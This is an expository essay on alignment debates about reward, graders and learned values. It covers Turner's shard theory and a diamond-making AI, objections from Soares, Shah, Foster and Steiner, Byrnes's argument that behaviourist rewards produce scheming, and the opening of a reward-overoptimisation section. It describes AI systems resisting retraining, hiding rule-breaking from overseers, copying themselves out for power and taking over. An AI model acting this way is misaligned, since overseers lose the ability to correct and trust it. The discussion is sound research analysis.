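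One commenter wrote a simple version of this idea as a formula. Let $o$ be what the agent observes, $a_i(o)$ how active value $i$ is in that situation, and $f_i(o)$ the list of weights that value $i$ gives to the possible actions. The agent's probabilities of taking each action are

$$\pi(o) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i a_i(o)\, f_i(o)\Big)$$

The softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to $e$ raised to that action's total weight. Suppose a woman passes a sweet shop and can go in or walk on. Three candy rules add 2, 1 and 0.5 to the weight for going in, concern for her teeth subtracts 1, and walking on has a weight of 0. The total for going in is 2.5, so she goes in 92 per cent of the time. Without the weakest candy rule she goes in 88 per cent of the time, and without the strongest one 62 per cent. Removing either rule makes her like candy less, but no deletion makes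 her do something bizarre. By contrast, one large error in a grader can determine what an agent does if the agent searches every plan for the highest score.

Turner also compares two pupils, one who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning. The first spends more time on test-taking tricks, and the second forgets some quizzes because she is reading physics books. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

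A value also doesn't have to be good in every situation. Turner imagines a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to change. But Charles Foster, who commented on Turner's drafts, pointed out that dependence on context can also be a weakness. An AI may learn a value in one context and not apply it in another where its designers need it. The candy example makes it plausible that small changes leave a value largely intact, but it is less reassuring about an AI that lacks concern for people in the situations where it has the most power over them.

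### Values as guides to a search

The candy rules affect what a person does next, but they need not score every possible future. Turner therefore calls literally maximising a value a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. Someone who really likes candy could still search for whatever makes the brain cells behind the candy rules fire fastest, but she would probably find a strange stimulus that had little to do with candy. For the same reason, Turner doubts that a brain scan would reveal a True Name of a person's values, the kind of formulation Wentworth wanted.

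One commenter objected that people can also turn a value into an explicit goal. Suppose value-child has to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. His old habits of hard work no longer fit his surroundings, but he can still make hard work an explicit goal, predict what will distract him and set himself new rules. The commenter expected highly reflective AI systems to do this with all their values, combine them into one utility function and maximise it. An AI's original concern for people might not survive the process. If the commenter is right, Turner's second claim describes an early stage of an AI's development and may not hold later.

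### Avoiding misleading thoughts

Turner's third claim relies on an agent's ability to predict the effects of its own thinking. For example, a writer can consider whether five more minutes of thought would improve a paragraph. Choosing what to think about is a decision, so her values influence it as they do her other decisions.

Suppose an AI that values diamonds could imagine, in detail, a superintelligence that would persuade it to approve a useless plan. If the AI thought the plan through, it might give the plan an enormous rating. But it first has to decide whether to do so, and it can predict that it would end up deceived and with few diamonds. In Turner's illustration, the AI rates the idea of evaluating the plan at −1, so it never evaluates the plan itself, which it would have given the largest number the computer can store.

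This requires the AI to recognise a dangerous line of thought from a rough description. The AI could plausibly recognise the danger of imagining a superintelligence bent on persuasion. It would have more difficulty with an idea that looks sensible until the AI has accepted it, such as the harmful ideologies Wei Dai had in mind. Turner expects such mistakes to stay rare because the AI isn't looking for them.

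Turner also imagined an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research group. The objection was that a smarter AI considers more options, which should bring back the optimiser's curse. Turner answered that an AI that valued diamonds would not choose to become smarter in a way it expected would make it fool itself. This protects the AI only from dangers it can foresee.

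### The planning procedure

Turner wrote a short piece of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, to show how such an agent might plan:

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences and scores them with its diamond value.
2. A learned generator proposes five modifications to the plan.
3. The agent predicts what the plan would lead to with the first modification. It accepts the modification if the score is higher, and otherwise tries the next.
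4. The agent repeats this with the improved plan until the generator finds no further improvement, then carries the plan out.

Carrying out the plan may involve another kind of search, such as a search for better ways to synthesise diamonds. Turner said the sketch left a lot out. Its code also mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the modified one, so as written it would never accept a modification.

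An argmax agent would compare every possible plan, while Turner's agent would consider only 1,000 modifications, in 200 rounds of five. If each modification has a one in 10,000 chance of being an exploit, the chance of meeting at least one is again 9.5 per cent. If the agent's generator has learned mostly from ordinary ways of getting diamonds and proposes an exploit only once in a million times, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. The benefit comes partly from considering fewer plans and partly from using a generator that rarely proposes exploits.

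Turner thinks his own planning works like this. If he is choosing between three research directions and is grumpy when he considers the second, he may wrongly reject it. He does not expect to die from such a mistake, because the plans he considers rarely contain large errors. He accepts that no one can avoid the optimiser's curse entirely. Errors can still build up over many rounds, because his procedure keeps changes that raise the score, including those that only seem to be improvements.

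Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, said in a 2023 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP that values affect both which plans people think of and how they compare them. For example, someone who wants to get his mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her. He is unlikely to think of an explosion that throws her body out, although that would also get her out.

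Rohin Shah thought Turner's program looked like a grader-optimiser, because its loop seems to exist only to find plans that the diamond value scores highly. Turner answered with his distinction between using a score and wanting one, and added that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans. An agent rewarded in the past for getting diamonds would generate ways to get diamonds, while one rewarded for high scores might generate a plan to study the scoring program. Turner compared them to an animal-welfare activist and a businessman, who both judge plans differently and come up with different ones.

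Shah largely agreed but said that this made safety depend on the agent's history of rewards, which Turner's argument about motives had not covered. Shah is right that the loop alone does not make the agent safe, since the same loop with another generator could be dangerous. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition that distinguished the two kinds of agent.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner's account of where such values come from starts with what reward does in training. In a simple policy gradient method, if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the training algorithm changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

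$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, $\alpha$ is the learning rate (step size), and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The reward scales the change and sets its sign, but nothing in the formula makes it the agent's goal. What the agent learns to value depends on which computations produced the rewarded actions.

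Turner says the same of loss, the number that training is meant to lower. This is what he means when he compares reward to a chisel. Researchers often think of training as a search for a network with low loss. Shah compares that view to Newtonian mechanics and the step-by-step view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with.

Turner concluded that rewards matter most in the early and middle stages of training. A superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly set its learning rate to zero, so it would no longer matter how well a grader could score its plan for an advanced factory. There is a separate dispute about how accurate the earlier rewards must be. One commenter agreed with Turner about how training works but was more pessimistic, arguing that if reward doesn't determine what a system will value, designers may have less control over the result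 than they thought.

Turner's main evidence that the process can go well comes from people. The brain's reward circuits, which activate when someone eats sugar, for example, help shape what that person learns to want. Yet people don't aim only to activate those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to get as much reward as possible. Pope remarked to Turner that the person with the most reward activity in a day would not be Bill Gates or a genius physicist. According to Turner, people care about their families and friends because learning gave them values that differ from the reward that shaped them. A designer who tried to make an AI pursue its reward would give up the only process known to have produced human values.

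On AXRP, Pope argued for copying this process as closely as possible. He compared photographing a painting with painting a copy. A camera captures the colours more accurately, but a painter may also reproduce the texture or smell of the paint without knowing that these matter. Since nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope prefers to copy how they arise. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a camera gives much finer control over the features that people can measure. Pope replied that the analogy does not hold there, because no engineering method can yet build a capable AI to a precise specification.

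The human evidence shows that learning from reward can produce a mind that cares about things other than reward. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in AI systems. Turner counts billions of people as evidence, but they share almost the same brain design and inherited reward circuits, so they are closer to one example than to billions. He acknowledges that AI systems will have different learning tendencies. Pope thinks the differences are narrowing, because both brains and language models learn mainly by prediction and to a lesser extent from reward.

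### Training an AI to value diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022), which appeared shortly before the three claims, describes how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes large numbers of diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. Since only diamonds count, the training can succeed even if the AI kills everyone. He made up the details to be concrete, and thought general AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot he describes.

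The trainers first teach a large network to predict several kinds of data, such as text and images. They then teach it to control a robot by imitating people in a simulation. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner assumes that the network will form a concept of a diamond similar to the human one.

Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching real diamonds. The robot can already recognise diamonds and walk towards things, so Turner expects that the easiest change for training to make is adding a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it". To prevent a general liking for gems or shiny objects, the trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner assumes that the robot does not yet understand its training and so can't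 hide its preferences. He also thinks an occasional mistaken reward will do little harm. The trainers don't have to define how pure a diamond must be, because the robot is drawn most strongly to typical diamonds.

To make the robot want more diamonds, the trainers offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average. They give it positive reward for taking the gamble and negative reward for refusing. Turner expects this to strengthen a preference for more diamonds, at least in similar choices, though it may also teach the robot to care a little about reward.

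The tasks then become harder, from simple walks to mazes and games of chess, and each ends with a diamond and a reward. The robot also learns to seek power, because power helps with many tasks. Mazes and games strengthen other values too, but diamonds are present every time. Turner assumes that training will keep strengthening the existing diamond value and will not replace it with one based on a stranger concept. A commenter doubted this for very large networks, because each training step may strengthen everything in the network that would have helped to earn the reward, so a value that formed early might not remain the strongest.

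As the AI continues learning to predict its observations, it has to predict its own decisions. A man who doesn't know that pretzels will tempt him will wrongly predict that he'll leave the house without eating. The AI similarly learns how its values affect its choices, and eventually how training changes those values. If it still cares mainly about diamonds, it will try to prevent changes that would lead it to make fewer. It can test an update on a copy of itself, examine the result and restore an earlier version if its values have shifted. Turner assumes that the AI understands enough to do this before training has weakened its diamond value.

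Finally, the AI takes over the world and resolves the conflicts between its values. One value might make it stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It would satisfy all its values better if it got the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones later. Turner expects many such adjustments to produce a single, stable utility function that gives diamonds a large weight.

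This ending is hard to reconcile with Turner's second claim, because an agent can maximise a utility function. He can still reply that the AI would avoid any maximisation method it expected to be misleading. But his defence then depends almost entirely on the third claim, and on the AI having kept the right values until that point.

### Soares's objections

Soares thought the plan would fail at several points. First, rewarding a robot for reaching diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the trainers then gave it tasks that required thought, they would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

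Turner replied that the mazes and chess games already require thought, and that he didn't mind if the AI also came to value understanding. He suggested that training with reward might take the AI beyond the people it imitates by finding better ways to combine the skills it copied from them. He compared this to simple statistical formulas, which often outperform human experts, possibly because experts are good at noticing what matters but bad at weighing it. The comparison makes greater-than-human ability conceivable, but doesn't show that Turner's training would produce it.

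Soares also expected the robot to want many things that resemble the intended goal, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style or being close to diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of his main worries, but he thought the trainers could probably prevent it with fairly simple measures. He also saw no reason such desires would have to replace a desire for diamonds instead of existing alongside it.

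The most serious objection concerns what happens when the AI reflects on its values. Soares observed that most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but someone could still drop a nuclear bomb. A person who reflects on this might decide to care more about distant people, or decide that she had cared too much about those in front of her. The stronger value may not survive reflection either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may eventually prevail. An AI that strongly values diamonds could similarly end up wanting something else.

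Turner replied that an AI whose decisions depended mainly on diamonds would reject a new set of values that led to no diamonds. He expected its different values to trade with one another. For example, if one kind of comet was better for making staples and another for making diamonds, the AI could use each for its best purpose. He said the reflection process did seem sensitive in some ways, and that the subject needed much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

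His reply works if the diamond value controls the AI's reflection as well as its ordinary behaviour. A commenter thought values connected with science or power would have more influence over reflection, because they would be more closely tied to the planning it uses. A person who wants ice cream whenever he sees it may treat that desire as an urge to manage, and an AI might treat its desire for diamonds the same way. Another commenter suggested having the AI reflect during training and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. The trainers would then have to distinguish a sincere conclusion from one the AI gave to earn the reward.

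Commenters also disagreed about what human history suggests. One noted that many people still want children despite contraception, even though evolution gave them a collection of separate desires instead of a single wish to spread their genes. Another answered that people tend to have fewer children as education and income rise.

Soares's last objection was that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked how to build an AI that would definitely optimise for one simple thing, even in an unrealistic model with unlimited computing power, because the answer would show how to direct an AI at a chosen target. Building an AI that made some diamonds while pursuing other goals would not show this. Turner said he had not claimed to solve MIRI's problem. He thought it was a poor choice of problem, because an agent that settles on maximising a single quantity is probably extremely hard to create,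 and because assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to think about searching every plan.

Turner had little evidence from AI systems at the time. He cited videos of trained agents that pursued unintended goals in new settings, which he considered weak to moderate support for shard theory. He could only conjecture that an AI would form the right concept of a diamond and then come to value diamonds, but he thought researchers could study both steps by looking inside existing networks. He was less sure how to establish that the diamond value would carry over to new situations and survive competition from the AI's other values. It was also unclear what would happen if the AI thought of itself as a robot and then discovered that it was running on a server farm, since its desire to be near diamonds might no longer apply to anything it could do.

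## Does the difficulty disappear or move into training? 2022–2025

Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI depends on training that gives it the right values. Rohin Shah objected in 2022 that this step can fail in much the same way as a grader. A values-executor, an agent like value-child that bases its decisions on the intended thing itself, goes wrong if its trainers instil the wrong values, just as a grader-optimiser goes wrong if its grader is wrong. Shah thought Turner had examined the risk of a wrong grader but ignored the risk of instilling wrong values, and that choosing between the designs required comparing both risks.

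Shah reasoned that any AI capable enough to be useful must select very strongly among plans, however it thinks. In nearly every alignment proposal he found promising, people supply information about what is good that influences how the system selects plans. If this process goes slightly wrong, the system selects just as strongly for something else. Value-child gets his values from his mother, and Shah asked why she wouldn't end up with "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

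He also doubted that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, because it matters where those plans come from. They might resemble plans that people have already tried, which would help until people wanted something new. They might come from the agent's values, in which case safety depends on those values. If nothing selected them strongly, the agent probably wouldn't be very capable.

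### Pictures of diamonds

Turner replied that Shah was treating a nearly unalignable design and a merely difficult one as equally bad. He argued that if training goes exactly as intended, an actor that wants high scores from a diamond-loving grader still doesn't make diamonds, while an AI that cares about diamonds does. He also repeated that imperfect values can still work.

Shah was worried that training could reinforce the wrong motives, and had not claimed that values must be perfect. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because she mistook them for real ones. Training then strengthens whatever in the robot favours pictures. Or suppose the robot makes real diamonds and she rewards it correctly, but it chose the plan to make pretty, transparent rocks. It may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

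In the quartz example, the trainer judged the result correctly, so even a perfect grader of results would have given the same reward. She would notice the mistake only if she could see the robot's reasons or also tested it with quartz. This supports Turner's doubts about perfecting the grader, but it also supports Shah's view that instilling values requires some kind of accurate evaluation.

Turner had argued that nothing in a values-executor optimises hard against its values, because the values direct the optimisation. Shah answered that this is why a wrong value is dangerous, since an AI that values pictures of diamonds will use all its intelligence to get pictures. In the candy example in Turner's defence, rules that pointed towards candy were removed or weakened, whereas Shah's trainer has added a rule that points towards something else.

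### Two successes or one

Charles Foster argued that Shah was conflating how the finished agent should make decisions with how to train an agent that makes them that way. Training can fail whatever the intended design, so Foster thought it fair to compare the designs on the assumption that training succeeds.

Foster illustrated what training has to achieve with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs towards a coin. One agent may have learned to act on the coin's location and another on its own distance from the right-hand corner. If the coin is always in that corner, the two behave alike. When someone moves the coin, only the first agent goes after it. Foster therefore wanted to know which condition an agent's choices depend on.

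To get diamonds from a grader-optimiser, designers must build a grader that the actor can't exploit and train the actor to base its choices on that grader's verdict. To get diamonds from a values-executor, designers need only train the actor to choose actions based on whether they lead to diamonds. In both cases the actor needs the right concept, either of the grader or of a diamond. Foster expected any difference in difficulty between the two concepts to be far smaller than the difficulty of building a grader that the actor can't exploit.

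The values-executor's concept of a diamond doesn't have to withstand every trick. Someone might fool the agent into making cubic zirconia, which looks like diamond. But an agent that wants diamonds also wants to avoid such mistakes, so designers can leave it to improve its own judgement.

Another participant expressed Foster's comparison as a sum. If $d_{\text{instil}}$ is the difficulty of giving an agent the intended aim and $d_{\text{eval}}$ is the extra difficulty of making evaluations match the thing evaluated, then

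$$d_{\text{values-executor}} = d_{\text{instil}}, \qquad d_{\text{grader-optimiser}} = d_{\text{instil}} + d_{\text{eval}}$$

A difficulty can't be negative, so the grader-optimiser can't be the easier of the two. Shah thought $d_{\text{eval}}$ would be close to zero for designers who had already solved the problem of instilling values. His argument has two steps:

1. To instil the right values, trainers must accurately evaluate the plans a model produces. Otherwise they will sometimes reward thoughts based on the wrong values.
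2. Trainers who can accurately evaluate the plans a model produces already have a robust grader.

Shah concluded that instilling values and building a robust grader are both "shadows" of the same deeper problem of accurately evaluating what the model produces. He called the argument loose, and allowed that solving 80 per cent of the evaluation problem might be enough to instil values, while a grader-optimiser might need more than 99 per cent of it solved.

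Suppose a grader wrongly gives a very high score to one plan in 10,000. A robot that tries plans at random during training will receive about one mistaken reward in 10,000 episodes, whereas a capable grader-optimiser would look for the wrongly scored plan and carry it out. Training therefore seems to need a much less accurate grader than grader-optimisation does.

But training is also a kind of search, because each mistaken reward makes similar plans more likely. If the frequency of a bad plan doubled with every round of training, ten rounds would take it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. Trainers can tolerate some mistaken rewards only if they correct them before bad plans become common, or if the rewards for good plans outweigh the mistaken ones.

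Shah asked Foster for a method that would instil values without also providing a robust grader, or for a failure that could affect only grader-optimisers. He expected to find a matching failure for values-executors every time. For example, a grader-optimiser might alter its own brain so that it feels as if it had lots of diamonds. A values-executor that saw diamonds whenever it received a reward might come to value the sight of them and alter its brain in the same way.

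The outcomes match but have different causes, because the grader-optimiser has the aim its designers intended while the values-executor has the wrong one. Shah didn't accept this as an advantage for Foster's side, because he thought a grader-optimiser went according to plan only if its grader was perfect. Foster counted only the actor's motive, because he did not make the comparable assumption that a values-executor's judgement could not be exploited.

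### Whether the agent works against itself

Foster had also argued that a grader-optimiser works against its own interests and would abandon the design if it thought about it. Shah's counterexample was AIXI, which gets its reward from outside and, by its own standards, would gain nothing by ceasing to pursue it. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much. The conflict is between the agent and the people who built it, and Shah thought a values-executor would have the same conflict with its builders if its values differed from theirs.

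Shah imagined an AI that values diamonds and discovers that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. It runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001 per cent is enormous. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so its search for efficiency also puts pressure on its concept of a diamond. Shah asked how this differed from an actor looking for errors in a grader.

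Foster replied that the AI would handle the question carefully because it wants diamonds. It might judge 99.9 per cent purity acceptable but first look for a way to commit to never lowering the threshold further. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would end up accepting about as much impurity as there was in the diamonds it originally learned from.

Foster's reply works for errors the agent would recognise, but an AI that sincerely regards quartz as diamond has no reason to be careful about quartz.

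### Byrnes on the missing programmer

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI systems might learn as the human brain does, made a similar objection to Turner in 2022. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds as she understands them. A values-executor pursues diamonds as the AI understands them, and a grader-optimiser pursues diamonds as the grader understands them. Either understanding may differ from hers. If the values-executor then finds a strange way to make what it considers diamonds, she will see an exploit where the AI sees a clever idea. Byrnes thought Turner's design seemed free of conflict only because Turner had left out the programmer, and that the conflict was still there "just off-stage".

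For the same reason, Byrnes didn't think the programmer would be protected if the AI is careful to avoid misleading ideas. The AI decides which ideas are misleading, and it may welcome ideas that she would consider disastrous.

Byrnes also argued that agents with graders can tolerate small errors too. A grader could compare each plan with a billion patterns that already have grades, then take a weighted average, so losing a few patterns would hardly affect the result. He suspected that Turner really objected to simple graders that are never updated, can't consider whether a plan seems "sketchy", and face an extremely large number of possible plans.

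After further discussion, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a note that an agent can use a grader to compare plans without being a grader-optimiser.

The note addresses Byrnes's general defence of graders, but the programmer and the AI may still have different ideas of what a diamond is. Turner's best answer to this problem is his example of the pink-diamond and white-diamond fanatics. He is right if mistakes in training produce differences like the one between pink and white diamonds. Shah's examples, pictures and quartz, involve mistakes that lead to no diamonds at all. Thought experiments can't establish which kind of mistake is more common.

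### Understanding the model's reasons

Foster suggested that the deeper problem was to understand the reasons behind a model's decisions. Trainers who understood those reasons could see which thoughts each reward was strengthening. They could then shape the right values even if the model's plans were too complicated for them to judge. The operators of a grader-optimiser could check why the actor expected a high score, and reject the plan if it relied on fooling the grader.

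Foster thought judging the plans themselves was close to hopeless. Plans branch and can leave later decisions to other agents. If a more capable AI is planning against its overseers, they may study its plan closely and still not see how it will defeat them.

Shah agreed and said that understanding the model's reasons would count as accurate evaluation. If people could see that an AI had made a plan to achieve their goals in the normal way, they could be confident in the plan without predicting its exact consequences.

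Shah and Turner had meant different things by "evaluation". Shah's wider meaning strengthens his claim that both designs depend on evaluation, but it also changes what a robust grader is. Turner's original target was a rule that scores plans, while a grader in Shah's sense may need to examine the internals of the system that proposed them.

Shah thought they had "basically converged", though they still preferred different designs. Foster accepted that values-executors weren't obviously better but found them more promising on balance. A grader-optimiser would remain safe only while people kept inspecting it, even if they had excellent tools for reading its thoughts, and it wouldn't want the inspections to succeed. Foster thought designers with such tools should use them to give the agent the right aim from the start.

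Shah replied that people don't know exactly what aim they want to give an AI. If he had to choose, he would choose a grader-optimiser. Trainers who instil a value must first decide whether to reward diamonds or sapphires. A grader can represent uncertainty about which is better, and give the highest score to a plan that helps people find out. People can also change what a grader-optimiser does after training by changing its grader.

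Foster thought this was useful but noted two limits to its advantage. First, trainers can instil an aim without defining it precisely, as when people taught an agent to do a backflip by rating its attempts. Second, a grader that is still learning what people want must score at least one plan for improving the grader above every plan for tricking it, or the actor will choose to trick it. Shah agreed with this condition, so the benefit he described still depends on a grader that resists exploitation.

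They disagreed less about what developers should do. Shah expected most AI systems in the near to medium term to pursue direct goals, even if developers trained them with debate or amplification. He valued those methods as ways to notice that an agent had learned a subtly wrong value. Turner also expected the methods to produce agents with direct goals, but he thought researchers who stopped picturing AI systems as grader-optimisers should spend less time on inexploitable graders and more on how rewards change a network.

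### Accuracy on the situations met in training

Another critic, apparently Charlie Steiner, argued that Turner's stories about value-child and the diamond robot also depended on robust rewards. He distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar situation. Some would never come up unless someone searched for them, such as a sequence of lights and clicks that brainwashes people into enjoying kicking puppies. Others are missing from the training data but follow naturally from how the world works, such as a series of online videos that teaches knitting.

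A robot that learns in the real world will keep meeting natural situations like these, and Steiner thought the reward had to stay accurate in all of them. For instance, the robot might hide a diamond from the system that evaluates it, which would then fail to reward the robot for being near the diamond.

One participant warned that a general demand for robustness could hide the question of which situations need accurate rewards, and asked for examples. Steiner listed faults he thought could matter: the evaluation software might freeze for a few minutes, the trainers might show the robot an unrepresentative range of diamonds, or some cubic zirconia might get mixed in.

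His explanation was that many similar concepts may lie close to the intended one. A roughly accurate reward will lead to the right concept if there are few, because the alternatives are far away, but if there are many, it could lead to any of several neighbours, and nothing in training would favour the one people meant. Repeated small errors could also move a value gradually, much as a person may change a political opinion as the culture around her changes, without ever noticing a conflict.

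This is a problem for Turner's expectation that the AI will eventually protect its love of diamonds. The AI can resist a change that it expects to lead to fewer diamonds, but each small shift also changes what it regards as a diamond.

Turner didn't think a more robust reward function was obviously the remedy, since designers might build one and still fail. He added that even if Steiner was right, this requirement was far weaker than the one Turner had rejected, which was to score every conceivable plan correctly. At most, trainers would have to assign rewards very carefully in every diamond-related situation that actually occurred in training, until the AI was intelligent enough to guide its own training.

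Turner is right that this is a much smaller task. But the robot's behaviour partly determines which situations occur, and a more capable robot will get into situations that are harder to judge, including some where it has hidden something. The task therefore grows during the period when Turner needs accurate rewards.

Steiner said he had accepted, for the sake of argument, a premise he didn't believe. He had little hope that trainers could pick out human values by pointing a system in the right direction once. He expected the AI to need and want human feedback, and to be able to reflect on itself.

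In a later exchange, a critic of shard theory questioned whether designers could find the right sequence of training tasks. If every task is simple, the agent may learn rules that have nothing to do with people. If the tasks become complex too quickly, the agent may learn nothing, or unintended rules that work slightly better than nothing. Turner replied that values might form so easily that the obvious methods work, though nobody yet has grounds to be confident of this.

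The critic answered that designers still have to make many choices, and that a process can tolerate some bad choices but not others. Designers who don't understand the problem well may not see which choices matter. If ten choices mattered, and designers had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each right, they would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

### Rewards that teach an agent not to get caught

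Byrnes gave a reason to think that some reward errors are systematic, first at length in *Self-dialogue* (Byrnes, 2025) and then more briefly in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025). He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. This covers both a game score and a reward model that scores a language model's answers. Byrnes argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to cause serious harm.

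Byrnes's argument mainly concerns what he calls brain-like AGI, an AI with human-like general abilities that learns by methods similar to the brain's. He expects it to use a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, in which the system plans with a model of the world. He thinks the argument also applies to language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text. He said this was not the case in 2025.

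Trainers can punish only the lies and thefts they detect. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities to break a rule, and its overseers would catch it in 950 of them. It gets a reward of 1 for each undetected violation and a penalty of 10 for each detected one. An agent that never breaks the rule scores 0, and one that always breaks it scores −9,450. An agent that breaks it only when nobody will notice scores 50. Better detection shrinks this gain but doesn't remove it. If the overseers would catch 999 violations out of 1,000, the selective agent would still score 1.

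Developers could set traps for the AI by staging opportunities to misbehave and punishing it for taking them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doesn't think it would solve the problem. The AI would learn to recognise traps and still want to break rules when it is safe to do so, just as a prisoner who has failed to escape several times would still walk out if the guards were gone and the front door was open.

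Byrnes expects the AI to generalise from small undetected violations to larger ones. It would want to send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power. He argues that this would help with almost any aim, since even an AI that wants to write a great scientific paper could use help from a copy with money. He admits that reinforcement learning doesn't always discover the most effective strategy. His argument applies even if the AI doesn't want reward for its own sake, so Turner could be right about reward and still face this problem.

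Shah and Byrnes continued their disagreement in the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. Byrnes had argued that AI assistants could help people detect misbehaviour but would never be perfect. Shah replied that the assistants need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He thought Byrnes was imagining a perfect adversary but imperfect assistants.

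The rule-breaking example shows why Shah's standard is lower than perfection. The agent gains from breaking a rule only if its guess that nobody will notice is right at least 10 times out of 11 (about 91 per cent). If the overseers' failures are too unpredictable for the agent to reach that accuracy, selective rule-breaking gets less reward than honesty. But a more capable agent will predict those failures better, so the overseers have to improve as well.

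Byrnes answered that he was making a claim about what the AI would want, whether or not it ever got the chance to act on it. His example was a small child who enjoys climbing and may sincerely want to go to outer space. Adults can easily stop him from going, but to stop him from wanting to, they would have to prevent every earlier thrill of being high up. Byrnes conceded that comparably powerful assistants might keep an AI from sliding very far from minor dishonesty towards serious scheming. He worried that the assistants would scheme too, but accepted as valid Shah's reply that they could be built up by amplification from a trustworthy person.

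They also disagreed about how far ahead such an AI would plan. Shah noted that each reward covers only a limited period, so seizing power should appeal to an agent only if it pays off within that period, which was then short. Byrnes said that brain-like systems wouldn't have this limit, citing his ten-year-old son's thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected the reward period to grow to a year or more as developers gave AI systems longer tasks.

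Byrnes accepted that training on human preferences had not made language models want to escape and launch coups. He attributed this to their getting most of their abilities from predicting text and to their rewards covering short tasks. He was more worried about training with verifiable rewards, which had already produced models that lied and cheated, and thought it might become more dangerous as developers relied on it more.

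To deal with unreliable rewards, one commenter proposed that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from each reward. A plan with an estimated value of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 would then score 50. If a small, safe experiment reduced the standard deviation to 2, the plan would score 90, so the agent would have a reason to investigate new ideas before acting on them. The penalty doesn't help with well-hidden misconduct, though, because a grader that fails to detect the misconduct may also estimate low uncertainty.

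### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes favours a reward function that responds partly to what an agent is thinking. He believes the brain has such rewards and that they underlie people's kindness and respect for norms. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may give a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he cites human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions can produce agents that aren't ruthless. He does not claim to know the general principle behind them.

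A comment under *Reward Function Design*, apparently by Byrnes himself, distinguishes designing a reward function from designing an agent's motives. If designers could perfectly express the right motive in code, they could use that code as the reward and hope the agent learned the motive. But they could also drop reinforcement learning and put the code directly into the part of the agent that makes plans.

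A commenter on Byrnes's argument about scheming pointed out that it also applies to imperfect rewards for thoughts. If a reward depends on internal signs of sincerity, an agent could learn to produce those signs without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity rewards, which already depend on more than visible behaviour, make alignment harder. Reading an agent's thoughts would let trainers distinguish honesty from undetected lying only if the agent couldn't learn to produce misleading readings.

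### The robustness each side still accepts

Nobody in these exchanges thought that trainers must score every possible plan correctly to instil good values. Turner accepted, at most, that trainers must choose rewards carefully in the situations that arise in training, and only until the AI can protect its own values. He doubted that even these rewards had to be free of mistakes. Steiner held that rewards must stay accurate as the AI meets new situations, and that the AI must also come to want correction.

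Shah requires evaluation that the model can't systematically exploit at its current level of ability, and he would apply this to both values-executors and grader-optimisers. Foster instead requires understanding why a model makes its decisions. He suspected that with enough of this understanding, people might no longer need to evaluate individual plans, though he wasn't confident.

Byrnes sets the strictest requirement. He thinks that, for the kind of AI he has in mind, rewards based on behaviour would need perfect detection, which he considers unattainable. He proposes rewards that respond to the agent's motives instead, but he has not yet worked out which of these would be safe.

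## How far an imperfect grader can be optimised, 2022–2026

Shah, Steiner and Turner disagreed about how accurate a grader must be, and argued from thought experiments. In October 2022, shortly before most of that exchange, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published measurements of what happens when engineers optimise a language model increasingly hard against a flawed grader. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, became the starting point for later work on the question.

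### Gold and proxy reward models

Collecting enough human judgements for such measurements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and used 90 per cent of the labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

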